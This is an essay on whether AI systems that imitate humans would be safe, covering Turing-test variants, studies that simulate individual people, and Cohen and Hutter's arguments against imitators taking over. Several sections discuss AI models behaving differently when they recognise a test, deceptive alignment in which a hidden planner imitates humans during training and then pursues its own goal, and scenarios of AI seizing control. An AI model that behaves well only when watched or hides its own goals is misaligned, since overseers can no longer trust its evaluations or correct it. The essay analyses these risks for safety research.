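Judges can only respond to what happens in the conversation. A commenter on a forum post about Jones and Bergen's first paper tried their public website and opened with "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" The machine answered eight, claimed to have counted again and repeated its answer. The human correctly said nine and seemed puzzled by the follow-up. The question exposed the machine at once, and small talk would not have revealed this mistake. This was only one game, though, and the commenter did not know which model was playing.

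Robert French, a cognitive scientist, proposed a more systematic approach in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). His questions tested associations that people pick up without noticing. For example, an interrogator might ask for a rating from 0 to 10 of "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear. The interrogator would put the same questions to a sample of people before the test, then check which witness's ratings were closer to the sample's. French argued that only a machine that had experienced the world as humans do could get such ratings right. Peter Turney, a computer scientist, disputed this in 2001 with a program that rated words by how often they occurred together on web pages. Language models learn from far more text, so French's claim about lived experience now looks doubtful. His method is still useful because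 many ratings together may reveal a difference that no single answer does.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass a test of fixed length, say an hour, whatever it was asked, just by looking up its replies. Only a finite number of sensible conversations can be typed in an hour, so a team of programmers could in principle write them all down in advance. The machine would find a stored conversation that began with everything typed so far and print its next line. In a later version, the programmers wrote every reply as one particular person, Aunt Bubbles, would have given it, which comes close to the human imitations that Cohen had in mind.

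Block wanted to show that good conversation does not prove intelligence. His machine, which looks up its replies in a table, also raises a problem for safety testing, because the table's entries can be unrelated to one another. A judge sees only one path through the table in each conversation, so a million harmless conversations would provide no evidence about an entry that no judge had reached.

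Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, replied in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that the table could not exist, because its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If a judge has only 1,000 sensible messages to choose from at each turn, a very conservative figure, there are 10⁸¹ possible sequences after 27 turns. That is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that can handle a long conversation with an unpredictable judge must therefore produce its replies from something much more compact than a list. Shieber compared the test to an interactive proof in computer science, where a verifier asks random questions and becomes almost certain of a claim without checking every case.

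This is a good answer to Block on intelligence if the test is long, but only a partial answer on safety. A compact program can't store every conversation, but it can contain an exception that takes up almost no space, such as copying the human unless a certain phrase appears. Judges who don't know the phrase would find the exception only by chance.

### Tests that the system can recognise

The most worrying exception would be an AI that acted human only while it was being tested. The 2025 forum post *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* assumed a copy so good that no detector of any practical size could tell it from the original. A commenter objected that a clever AI might realise it was being tested, act human until the test ended, and then pursue its own goals. The post's author replied that such a system would fail the test, because at some point it would behave differently from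 the human.

The commenter replied with an analogy. A bank tests applicants for trustworthiness and hires someone who passes, but the new teller steals everything within reach and flees. Nobody would say that the teller had failed the test after all, because a test is meant to find things out before they matter. The commenter added that the test would be nearly worthless if the bank had also advertised the job on a private forum for brilliant con artists, and that the bank would do better not to attract them.

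The post's author and the commenter were arguing about different things. The author meant a mathematical property, which a system has or lacks whether or not anyone can check, and compared it to a building's centre of mass. The commenter meant a procedure carried out before relying on the system. The property may well be worth having, but no procedure can observe it directly, because much of it concerns situations that have not happened yet. Another participant asked how long the system had to remain indistinguishable, and pointed out that good behaviour so far does not guarantee good behaviour later. The author replied that training favours the smallest model that imitates the human, which would have no room for a hidden agenda. A Turing test can't confirm that claim about how training works.

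There is evidence that language models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, published joint experiments in which models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked like an evaluation. The models were less likely to take secret, forbidden actions when they wrote this, and the researchers found evidence that recognising the test was part of the cause. In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and that it behaved somewhat worse when researchers suppressed its internal representations of that idea. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models with reinforcement learning as well as on human text, so the findings do not show that a pure imitation would do the same.

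In the San Diego experiments, the prompts stated that the models were taking part in a test. The scores are therefore a fair measure of how well a model can pass for a person when instructed to, but weak evidence of what the same model does when nobody has mentioned a test.

More test rounds would not help if the system can tell them apart from real use. The rule of three assumes that both come from the same source, so even three million clean rounds would set no limit on how often such a system misbehaves at work. Testers could instead pick real tasks at random, ask the human to do them too, and check whether the results differ. As long as the system cannot tell which tasks they will pick, it cannot behave well only on those. This would work well for a program that answers too many invitations, which the owner can correct after a month, but it would catch a program that forwards the inbox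 to a stranger only after the mail had been sent.

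## Which human tasks would an imitation have to match?

An imitation has to match the human on the tasks its operators give it and on whatever else those tasks depend on. It is hard to say in advance how much that includes. A programmer hired to write code, for example, may also have to answer when a colleague asks why she wrote it that way or mentions the last project they worked on together.

Current systems come close to matching people's short written answers and the opinions of large groups. They are much less reliable at predicting what one particular person will do in a new situation. Researchers have hardly tested them on the jobs Michael Cohen had in mind.

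### Childhood memories

In the comments under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Dai asked Cohen whether his imitations would think of their childhoods and, if so, where the memories would come from. Cohen answered that they would, "to the extent these are necessary to complete tasks like a human would." A good enough imitation would have childhood memories without having had a childhood, so he supposed these memories would count as false.

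Cohen also described how an imitation might be unable to hold a conversation. Suppose the recorded household never had one, and the system could not work out how to converse from the other tasks it had seen. It would then stop acting like a human as soon as someone asked about its childhood. Cohen thought engineers could largely avoid this by recording people doing the kinds of tasks the system would be used for, including conversation.

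His examples of such work included monitoring computers and people, writing code, managing other imitations, reporting to a boss and making money. Some were attacks, such as breaking into computer systems. He also listed learning new skills from a textbook, but took this back when Dai pointed out how little the copies might remember.

Few of these jobs seem to require memories of childhood, but most require memories of some kind. A manager has to remember what she promised last week. Dai asked what would happen if the recordings contained no conversations about a certain period of life. The imitation would presumably invent something plausible. If it later remembered its inventions, they might eventually contradict each other, and it might realise that they were false. A human who discovered that their memories were false might panic, and so might a faithful copy, but a less faithful copy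 might do something else because nothing in its training resembled the situation.

Cohen replied that training would favour consistency wherever it helps predict what people do. If the people in the household stay consistent with what they said earlier, a policy that contradicts its own earlier statements predicts the recordings badly and becomes less probable. This only helps if the recordings show people returning to something they said earlier. A recording of one afternoon contains little evidence about what they would still remember months later. Cohen considered these problems minor compared with the usual fears about AI, because he doubted that well-adjusted people would kill everyone, however strange their situation became.

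Dai also found a more basic inconsistency. In one version of the design, the system stays uncertain between several possible policies and takes turns with the real humans. If it picked a policy again for every reply, it might call the weather good and then, a moment later, bad. Cohen proposed that it keep one policy until the humans next took a turn. He conceded that replies before and after the humans' turn could still contradict each other.

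### How wide does the match have to be?

Typed conversation is only a small part of what people do. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a much wider test, the *total Turing test*, in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991). To pass, a robot must do everything that people can do with objects and other people, in a way that people cannot distinguish from a human's. For example, it would have to carry shopping upstairs and comfort a crying child as well as talk.

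Cohen's imitations would act only through a keyboard, so they would not need bodies. But they would receive images, audio and video, so they would have to notice roughly what a person notices. An imitation monitoring a security camera would be a poor one if it missed a man climbing the fence, however good its written reports were.

A system might also pass for a person for five minutes but not for five months, because a person would learn and change in that time. It might reproduce the average behavior of a population without resembling anyone in it, or resemble one person closely but be useless as a model of anyone else. It might be accurate on routine work but not in emergencies if it learned from recordings of ordinary life, which contain few emergencies.

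A result for one kind of match is weak evidence about the others. A reader told that an AI "behaves like a human" needs to know which human, doing what, and for how long.

### Six tasks in language and vision

The widest set of imitation tests comes from the laboratory of Gabriel Kreiman, a neuroscientist at Boston Children's Hospital. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected responses to six tasks from 636 people and 37 AI models. The three language tasks were captioning a picture, giving the first word that comes to mind after a cue word, and holding a conversation. In the three vision tasks, participants named the main colour of a picture, listed three things they saw in it, or looked at it while a camera tracked their eyes.

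Other people then saw one response at a time and judged whether it came from a human or a machine. Half the responses were human. The researchers also trained simple programs to make the same judgement. The table gives the share of responses each kind of judge classified correctly, averaged over the models. A dash means Zhang and colleagues describe the result but give no figure in the main text.

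| Task | People judging human responses | People judging machine responses | Programs judging human responses | Programs judging machine responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture captions | 67% | 46% | 72% | 83% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | – | – |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 65% | 67% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | – | – |
| Objects seen | 53% | 63% | 90% | 72% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 79% | 80% |

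Averaged over the two kinds of response, people's accuracy was only 53–58% on every task. The programs were right 81% of the time on the lists of objects, so the total variation distance between the human and machine lists was at least 0.62. They also did much better than people on word association, but worse on colour. Many of these models seemed human only because the human judges were poor at telling the difference.

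Eye movements show this best. As a check, the researchers laid the eye movements from one picture over a different picture, and judges were right about these only half the time. If judges cannot tell that someone was looking at another picture, fooling them shows very little about whether a machine looks at the world as humans do.

The format also mattered a great deal. In the main conversation task, judges read finished transcripts. When judges could instead question a human and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, at the same time, they correctly identified which was which in every game. They made some mistakes against Meta's Llama 3 with its safeguards switched off, but became more accurate as the conversations grew longer.

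Zhang and colleagues also gave all six tasks to a single model, GPT-4o. Judges were right between 44% and 56% of the time, about the same as guessing. In the live five-minute games in San Diego, however, interrogators judged GPT-4o to be the human only 21% of the time when it had no persona. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but questioning can evidently still expose a model that looks human on six tasks.

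### Good answers and human answers

Doing a task well is different from doing it as a human would. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a picture in which a dog is so well hidden that people take it for a wolf. A machine that also answers "wolf" is wrong, but it imitates people well. Among their captioning models, GIT scored higher than BLIP on a standard measure of quality, but BLIP was harder to tell from a person.

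Chess makes it easier to measure the difference between playing well and playing like a human, because computers have long played better than any human. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used millions of online games to train a program called Maia to predict the move a person would make instead of the best one, with separate versions for players of different strengths. Maia chose the player's move about half the time, more often than ordinary chess engines did, and each version was most accurate for players close to the strength it had learned from. Maia therefore reproduces many human mistakes, including some that players rated a few hundred points higher would avoid.

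The same researchers later adjusted Maia to individual players and predicted their moves even more accurately. But those players had left records of thousands of games, all with the same rules and pieces, and the records showed everything the player could see in each position. Few jobs produce such good data. A manager may face a particular kind of crisis only twice in her career, and much of what she was thinking about at the time goes unrecorded.

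### Choices in psychology experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a much wider range of decisions with one model. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as text. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose a spaceship to take them to a planet where they might find treasure. The team then trained Llama 3.1, an existing language model, to predict the choices, and named the resulting model Centaur.

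In the first test, Centaur had to predict the choices of people whose data it had not seen. Binz and colleagues report the average logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the participants' actual choices. Converted back to probabilities, these averages are about 64% for Centaur, 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for each experiment. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

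Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on tasks further from its training data. When they replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur gave a typical human choice a probability of 60%, against 54% for the specialised model. It also did well in a game with three options, although it had never been trained on one with exactly three. On logic questions, which they had deliberately left out of training, Centaur gave a typical answer only 19%, up from 15% for Llama. So the training helped even there, but Centaur was still far from predicting people's answers reliably.

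In these tests, Centaur predicted a person's next choice after seeing that person's actual earlier choices. An imitation doing a job has to continue from its own choices, which is harder. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play one of the games by itself, it scored 54.1 on average, close to the human average of 52.8. In another game, it reproduced the variety among human players, some of whom plan ahead while others mostly repeat what has worked.

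In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) suspected that Centaur relied on patterns in the choices without understanding the task. They took the four tasks it predicted best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. On two, it did so even when they deleted everything except the choices.

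The false order is perhaps a slightly unfair test, because the transcript showed a person who was not obeying it, so a good predictor of that person should not obey it either. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. But the result with the bare choices is hard to dismiss. People tend to repeat or alternate their answers, and a program can predict quite well from these habits alone. They would not help a copy whose boss had just given it a new kind of job.

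*Centaur: A model without a theory*, by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, reports that Centaur lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly when an experimenter changes a task in simple ways. University of Edinburgh lecture slides describe one of their tests, in which Centaur perfectly recalled lists of up to 64 digits, while most people manage about seven. When Centaur failed, it lost the whole list, whereas people forget parts of it. Its answers had looked human on the shorter lists used in the experiments in its training data.

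Centaur's memory probably comes from the language model it was built on. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that language models have become better than people at predicting the next word, partly because the models have stronger short-term memory and remember their training examples better. More training on human choices may hide such an ability on familiar tasks without removing it.

Some critics object mainly to the claim that Centaur explains the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, thinks it leads to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. This objection is serious for psychologists, who want to know why people choose as they do. Someone who only wants a safe worker could accept a model of behaviour alone, if the behaviour stays human when the task changes. The digit test suggests that Centaur's behaviour does not always stay human.

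### Copies of particular people

Centaur mostly learned how participants in general behave. The best-known attempt to copy individuals began in 2024, and the researchers have since repeated the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on topics such as politics, religion and family. They also took a personality test and played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger.

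The researchers removed the answers Claude was supposed to predict, gave it the remaining information about one person at a time, and asked it to answer as that person would. Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything. People do not always give the same answer twice, so their own consistency is a reasonable standard for a copy.

| What the model knew | Survey answers matched | Personality (correlation) | Economic games (average error, 0–1 scale) |
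|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and other demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Always choosing the most common survey answer, which requires knowing nothing about the person, would have been right 59.3% of the time. The best copies closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency, which is impressive for two hours of conversation and a questionnaire.

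The interviews began with the participant's life story, including childhood, so they also offer some evidence on Dai's question. A copy given this story did no better overall than one given only survey answers. The interview helped more with questions about work, religion and social class, while the survey helped more with attitudes. Deleting a random 80% of the interview lowered accuracy by only about two points. Detailed memories seem to matter little for answering a questionnaire, though an old friend would quickly notice if they were missing.

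In the economic games, the copies were no more accurate than a program that predicted the average choice for everyone, even when they had the interview and survey answers. They also chose the options that earned the most money more often than the participants did. Park and colleagues suggest that people's descriptions of themselves don't capture how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This gap matters more for safety than a wrong answer about religion, because a copy with a job would regularly have to act on incentives.

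Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They use *digital twin* to mean a language model given a large amount of information about one person, in this case the person's answers to more than 500 questions. In an earlier test on the same people, twins were about 72% accurate, which was 88% as accurate as the people were at repeating their own answers. But many of that test's questions came from well-known experiments, which might have been described in the language model's training data.

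Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, privacy and luxury goods. They scored each of the twins' answers by its distance from the person's real answer, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The twins averaged 0.748, slightly above the 0.746 scored by a model given only demographic facts. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

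The 500 answers were more useful for telling people apart. The twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real people's answers, compared with 0.15 using demographic facts alone. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins differed from one another exactly as the people did. The twins were also too similar to each other on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Earlier tests may have looked better because the twins were repeating published results. People tend to stay with a preselected option. The twins reproduced this habit strongly in a classic experiment, but not in a new one that Peng and colleagues had designed.

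Park's copies agreed more often with the person they were imitating (73% of the time) than with a generic simulation (64%), whereas Peng's twins were closer to a generic model than to their own humans. Peng's main results used GPT-4.1, which is much older than Claude Opus 5.5, although the newer models the team tried did not help. Park's target questions were also closer to the information the copies had. Someone would have to run Peng's 19 studies with Park's copies to find out how much each difference matters.

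Neither study followed anyone for long. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch panel whose members answer questions over many years. They built copies of members from answers given before 2023 and compared the copies' answers with the same people's later ones. As a group, the copies' answers came closer to the real spread of answers, especially on stable values, but their predictions for individuals remained limited.

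Groups are easier to match than individuals because individual errors can cancel out. Suppose 60% of people support a policy. A program that says yes at random 60% of the time will reproduce the poll almost exactly, but it will agree with any given person only 52% of the time on average. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a total variation distance of about 0.06 between simulated and real answers to opinion surveys, both for its own small model and for Claude Opus 5.5. That accuracy would be very useful to a pollster, but Cohen's household consists of particular people whom the operators chose because they were happy and earnest, and an average European would not be a substitute for them.

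### Does success on one task carry over to another?

Accuracy on one task often does not carry over to another, even when the model and the person stay the same. In Park's experiment, interview and survey answers made the copies much better at predicting attitudes and personality, but slightly worse at telling participants apart in economic games. In the games, the correlation with people's real choices fell from 0.56 with demographic facts to between 0.45 and 0.50 with the interview and survey answers.

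Park and colleagues trained an openly available model on other people's choices in the same games, but this did not solve the problem. The trained model gave the same answer for nearly every participant. Its average error fell to 0.24, but its choices tended to be more generous than the participants', whereas the untrained copies had put too much weight on earning money.

Centaur did not transfer well either. Although it had learned from millions of human choices, it did worse than GPT-4.1 when Peng and colleagues used it as the basis for their twins. Possible reasons they mention include limitations of the underlying Llama model and the way they had formatted the questions. Their ordinary twins did relatively well on questions about reasoning and technology, but worse on politics and on questions where people like to give a respectable answer.

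Imitations showed some transfer between similar tasks. Centaur, trained on a task with a story about spaceships, could also predict people's choices when the story was about magic carpets, and Park's copies could predict a person's view on one survey question from answers to others. An imitation may therefore manage a new task that differs from the recorded ones only in its details, but good results on questionnaires are a much weaker reason to trust it with money.

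None of these experiments compared a copy with its human at writing code for a month, monitoring a computer network or managing a team. Language models can do some of this work very well, but doing it well does not show that they do it as a particular person would, just as a chess engine's strength does not make it a good model of a club player. To learn whether a copy of Cohen's household manages people as the household does, researchers would have to record the household managing people, give the household and the copy the same new problems, and compare what they do, including when a project fails or an employee lies.

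## Would a faithful imitation of a human be safe?

Suppose that engineers solved the problems of recording and testing, and built a copy of Michael Cohen's household that did what its members would do in any situation. It would very probably not try to kill everyone, because hardly any human would. But it would have human faults, and its operators might give it power that no human has ever had. There is therefore much stronger reason to trust it not to cause human extinction than to trust it not to abuse power.

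### Why extinction would be a poor imitation

Cohen and Hutter begin by arguing that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not take control of humanity and then let everyone die. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did both would be easy to tell from a human, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans better than that.

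In their view, this puts the burden of proof on the critics. Training pushes an imitator toward safe behaviour, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain, step by step, how training would fail to produce that behaviour. They take the opposite view of AI agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible. They would like regulators to restrict those agents without placing the same restrictions on imitators.

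The argument covers systems that only imitate, but developers of language models usually add reinforcement learning (RL), with a penalty for straying too far from the original imitation. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalty may not control an advanced agent if the imitation is a Bayesian predictor, which weighs many possible explanations of its data.

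Even for pure imitators, safety depends a lot on what it means to imitate "well". A system could have an excellent training score and still, very rarely, do something no human would do, like the email program that forwards the inbox. To rule this out, Cohen and Hutter need to show that nothing inside the system would push it toward such an action. They spend most of their paper trying to do this by answering six arguments, which they collected from essays, forum posts, a research paper, a short story and a tweet, and restated in their own words.

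### Goals inside the predictor

Four of the six arguments describe ways in which an accurate predictor of humans might end up pursuing something else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, published two arguments that such an imitation might be dangerous. In one, from 2008, he pointed out that a good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to and think about. A component that makes these decisions in pursuit of accuracy might conclude that it could predict better if it first took over the world and used all its resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this component has only ever affected the calculation it is part of, so the simplest account of its past effects ends when the prediction comes out. To plan a takeover, it would need a more complicated account in which its choices also affect the outside world, and it would have no evidence for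 that addition. A hardware flaw might conceivably let a calculation affect the outside world, but the component would have no reason to look for one.

Yudkowsky's second argument, from 2023, is that a program able to simulate a human working out how to reach a goal must contain the ability to reach goals, and that this ability might then be used to take control. Cohen and Hutter answer that human planning is "a bit lazy", so simulating it does not require a planner that considers every possible means. They also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. An imitator might work out which emails a person would send to get some computers manufactured, but the computers won't be made unless something sends the emails, and nothing in the argument explains why the part that made the plan would also send them.

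In a 2022 story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, an AI comes to believe it is a character in a tale about a superintelligence, and continues the tale by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter think an imitator would have no reason to prefer this explanation of its data to the true one, which is that people wrote the data, unless somebody deliberately started such a story. Even then, it would write what a human author would write, and human authors can describe a machine conquering a fictional world without knowing how to conquer the real one.

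An unusual argument comes from Paul Christiano, who thought it might be correct for the advanced systems that people will eventually build. A predictor that considers every explanation of its data might give significant weight to the possibility that intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting the data. Those beings could broadcast accurate human behaviour for a long time, then insert a well-timed "mistake" that helps them gain control of our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that to broadcast the right data, the beings would first have to pick our world at random from all the worlds worth influencing. An explanation that picks our world from the same collection without involving any beings is simpler and fits the data equally well.

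The replies to Yudkowsky's first argument and to Christiano assume that the learner favours simple explanations. That is reasonable for Cohen's idealised learner, which is designed to favour them. But engineers don't know exactly which explanations a large neural network favours, so for real systems these two replies make the scenarios they address seem less likely but don't rule them out.

### Is perfect planning easier to learn than human planning?

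In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger argued that a learning system's preference for simple solutions could make imitation unsafe. People plan, so a system that learns to copy their decisions should learn something like the planning process that produced them. It probably won't learn that process exactly, so it might learn a planner whose aims differ from the human's, and acquiring power could help such a planner achieve those aims.

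In Krueger's example, a system imitates a person who plans only a limited time ahead, or who cares about a result only up to a point, but it might learn the same planner without those limits. A manager who wants a contract signed sends two reminders and stops, while a planner with no limits would keep increasing the chance of a signature by any means it had. "Do what best achieves the aim" is also shorter to state than "do what this manager would do to achieve the aim", which would have to include her habits, patience and schedule.

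Cohen and Hutter answer that an imitator has to account for all its data, and that the longer description makes up for its length by predicting the data better. Suppose a simple learner halves its confidence in a description for every extra binary digit, and describing the human planner takes 20 more digits than describing the optimal one. The learner starts with odds of 2²⁰ to 1, about a million to one, in favour of the optimal planner. Suppose also that whenever the manager gives up or forgets something, the human description gave her action twice the probability that the optimal one did. Each such action then halves the odds. They are even after 20 of these actions, and about a million to one in favour of the human planner after 40. A week of office recordings would contain far more than 40 such actions.

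A mixed explanation, in which people act like people in general but plan optimally in a few special situations, does no better, because it has to describe human planning anyway and then list the exceptions. Engineers also couldn't easily train the system on only optimal decisions, because people can't reliably recognise them. Cohen and Hutter add that no human has ever behaved optimally, if that includes taking over the world to be sure, and that even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from an optimal planner.

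The calculation only works for recordings in which the two planners would act differently. If every recorded project ended within a week, and nobody in the recordings had a chance to prepare for later projects, a planner that looks a week ahead and one that looks ahead forever might have made the same choices. In that case, the recordings would leave the odds unchanged. So the reply is convincing for a planner that aims to conquer the world in every context, but less convincing for one that is slightly too persistent and has never had an opportunity to show it.

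Krueger did not claim to have settled the matter. He thought that errors in copying might be fairly harmless, and that engineers might restrict the learner to types of model that can't easily represent planning. He also mentioned a problem that has little to do with simplicity. The human may know things the imitator does not, and without that knowledge the solution may look very different.

### Could a hidden planner survive training?

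More data can correct a planner that behaves differently from the human, but not one that behaves the same until training is over. Researchers call this possibility *deceptive alignment*. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described it in 2019, and Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitators roughly as follows:

1. Training produces a neural network that contains a planner with a goal of its own.
2. The planner works out that it is in training, and that training will alter it if the network's output differs from what the human did.
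3. It therefore makes the network produce what the human would do, so that training leaves it alone.
4. Once the operators put the system to work, it pursues its own goal.

On the training data, this network would look just like an honest imitator. Hubinger and colleagues said only that this might happen. Their examples were RL agents, but Hubinger has said that the reasoning applies to any kind of machine learning.

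Cohen and Hutter first object to the second step. During training, the planner's only use is to help predict the next human action. This doesn't require it to represent a future in which the network still exists, or to identify itself with a program on a computer on Earth. It can treat the current prediction as the only thing it affects. To plan for the day when the operators start using the system, it would need extra beliefs that training doesn't reward.

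This is plausible for a system trained only on recordings of a household. But a system trained on the internet would have learned from many descriptions of how companies train AI, including descriptions of deceptive alignment. It could know that networks are trained without representing itself as one of them, though current language models, which have been through RL as well, sometimes produce text saying that they seem to be in a test. A frozen imitation in use would also receive people's replies to its messages, which are evidence that its outputs have effects, but by then training would no longer be shaping its goals.

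The second objection is that the planner could not protect itself from being changed by training. To behave like the human, the network must contain a part that calculates what the human would do. During training, the planner only has to approve that part's answer every time. "A rock could do that," Cohen and Hutter write. Training adjusts every number in the network to make the recorded action more probable, and the numbers that encode the planner would be more useful if they did something else, such as spotting unusual cases. If the planner rejects the answer, the prediction gets worse and training alters the planner. If it approves, training still makes a very large number of small changes, and the planner can't steer them all with only a yes or no.

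Cohen and Hutter compare an idle planner to a network's ability to recognise music, which gradually fades if the network learned to recognise both pictures and music but then trains only on pictures. They don't consider this objection conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built. It is weaker if the planner and the imitating part share parameters, since training would then preserve some of what the planner needs. It also gives no rate of decay, so a training run might end before an idle planner had disappeared.

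### Replacing officials one at a time

Cohen and Hutter consider what a single imitator would do. In *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, Roko Mijic tried to prove that a whole government of imitations would be safe. According to Doom Debates' *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!* (2025), he thinks aligning AI is easy but expects dangerous chaos and fighting over building superintelligence.

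Mijic's proof starts from a much stricter Turing test than the ones researchers have run. He assumes that for any human, there is a machine whose output no detector can tell apart from that human's. The detector can be any combination of people and computers that uses at most 10³⁰ arithmetic operations in total. It can study many copies of the person and of the machine over about a year of life, including when they are sleepy, surprised or slightly drunk. Mijic thinks such machines must be possible because the brain computes something, and other hardware could in principle compute the same thing.

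Suppose the president of the United States is replaced by a machine copy. If this changed what happens in the world, or how likely each outcome is, the rest of the world would serve as a detector, because its history would show which president was the machine. By assumption, no detector can do this, so the replacement changes nothing. The same reasoning applies to each official replaced after that. Once everyone with any influence has been replaced, the world should have the same chances of war, prosperity or extinction that it had under human government. Mijic calls an AI aligned, in the weaker of his two senses, if it meets that standard.

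The rules may not allow a detector as large as the rest of the world. By a common rough estimate, a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, so eight billion people perform about 2.5 × 10³² in a year, which is 250 times the limit. Mijic could raise the limit, and he also suggests that a much smaller detector around each person would probably be enough.

A bigger problem is that small differences add up. A detector that has seen a limited amount of evidence will miss a sufficiently small difference. Call the original world W₀ and the world after n replacements Wₙ, and suppose that each replacement changes the probabilities of the world's possible histories by a total variation distance (TV) of at most δ. Then:

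TV(W₀, Wₙ) ≤ TV(W₀, W₁) + TV(W₁, W₂) + … + TV(Wₙ₋₁, Wₙ) ≤ nδ

With δ = 0.001, a hundred replacements change the probabilities by at most 0.1. A thousand could change them by 1, the largest value TV can have, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. To keep the total change below 0.01 after replacing eight billion people, δ would have to be less than about one in 800 billion.

Nobody could check this. Even for δ = 0.001, the best judge of a single history would be right only 50.05% of the time. By the usual formula for sample size, it would take about eight million histories to notice that she does better than chance, and the original president lives through each year only once. Mijic says that his argument requires only that such copies exist, and that engineers might find more practical ways to build and validate them. But a government that wants to rely on the proof still has to know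 how small δ is.

The true change may be far below nδ because errors in different directions can cancel, but copies made by the same method are likely to share their errors. If a chain of ten officers receives an illegal order and each would refuse with a probability of 30%, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. If each officer is replaced by a copy that refuses only 25% of the time, that chance rises to 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. The increase is less than 0.03, far below the maximum of 0.5 given by adding the ten individual differences, but it doubles the risk that the order is carried out.

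Cryptographers use the same step-by-step method in their proofs. It works there because the difference at each step is so small that the total stays close to zero even after billions of steps. Nobody has shown that the difference between a person and a copy could be nearly that small.

If the copies were perfect, Mijic's conclusion would follow, but people would be only as safe as they already are. A commenter objected that human governments are misaligned, citing dictatorship, corruption and wars of aggression. Mijic replied that an outcome no worse than the one without AI would be a great success compared with what pessimists expect.

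His stronger definition requires the copies to do as well, by some chosen measure, as the best possible team of up to ten billion humans, including people who have never existed. He applies the same replacement argument to that team. But there is a long historical record of ordinary people governing each other and no record of the ideal team, so somebody would have to work out who belongs in it before copying anyone.

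### Did humans lack the ability or the wish?

The preprint of Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, more than a year before *AI Magazine* published it. Matthew Barnett replied within hours, agreeing that imitation was probably safe, but he thought the paper's opening argument was weak. He wrote that no human has taken total control over humanity because no human has been able to, so history contains no evidence about what people would do if they could. An imitator with that ability might seize control and still be a perfectly good imitation.

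Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, defended it in the comments on Cohen and Hutter. He argued that most people who received $10 million would invest it safely rather than take great risks to turn it into $10 trillion, and that a good imitation would do the same. Barnett accepted that extra wealth matters less and less to people, and that imitations would therefore avoid very large risks. But he thought many people would take $10 trillion without everyone else's consent if they could get it and keep it. He would have been surprised if the share were below 10%, while Grilo thought the share was very small. Neither had data, and data would be hard to get, since even an honest survey answer is weak evidence of what someone would do with that much money.

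Barnett is right about the history, but his objection does little to weaken the other half of the argument, because a person who wants to rule the world usually wants there to be people in it. Grilo made this point about praise, which someone has to give. Barnett was also "pretty confident" that the vast majority of humans would not want extinction, though he stressed that he was extrapolating to a situation nobody has been in.

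Cohen and Hutter argue that imitators would not cause extinction. Their conclusion could be true even if copies of an ambitious person ran a lasting dictatorship, which most people would still call a catastrophe. It therefore does not show that a faithful imitation would be safe no matter how much power it had.

Barnett was optimistic because he thought imitators would not have "godlike powers." He added that relying on an AI system's weakness is a poor long-term strategy, because almost any system is safe if it is weak enough. His reason also fits badly with Cohen's original plan, in which the copies might police AI development, because that role would give them the kind of power Barnett was counting on them not to have.

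### A thousand fast copies

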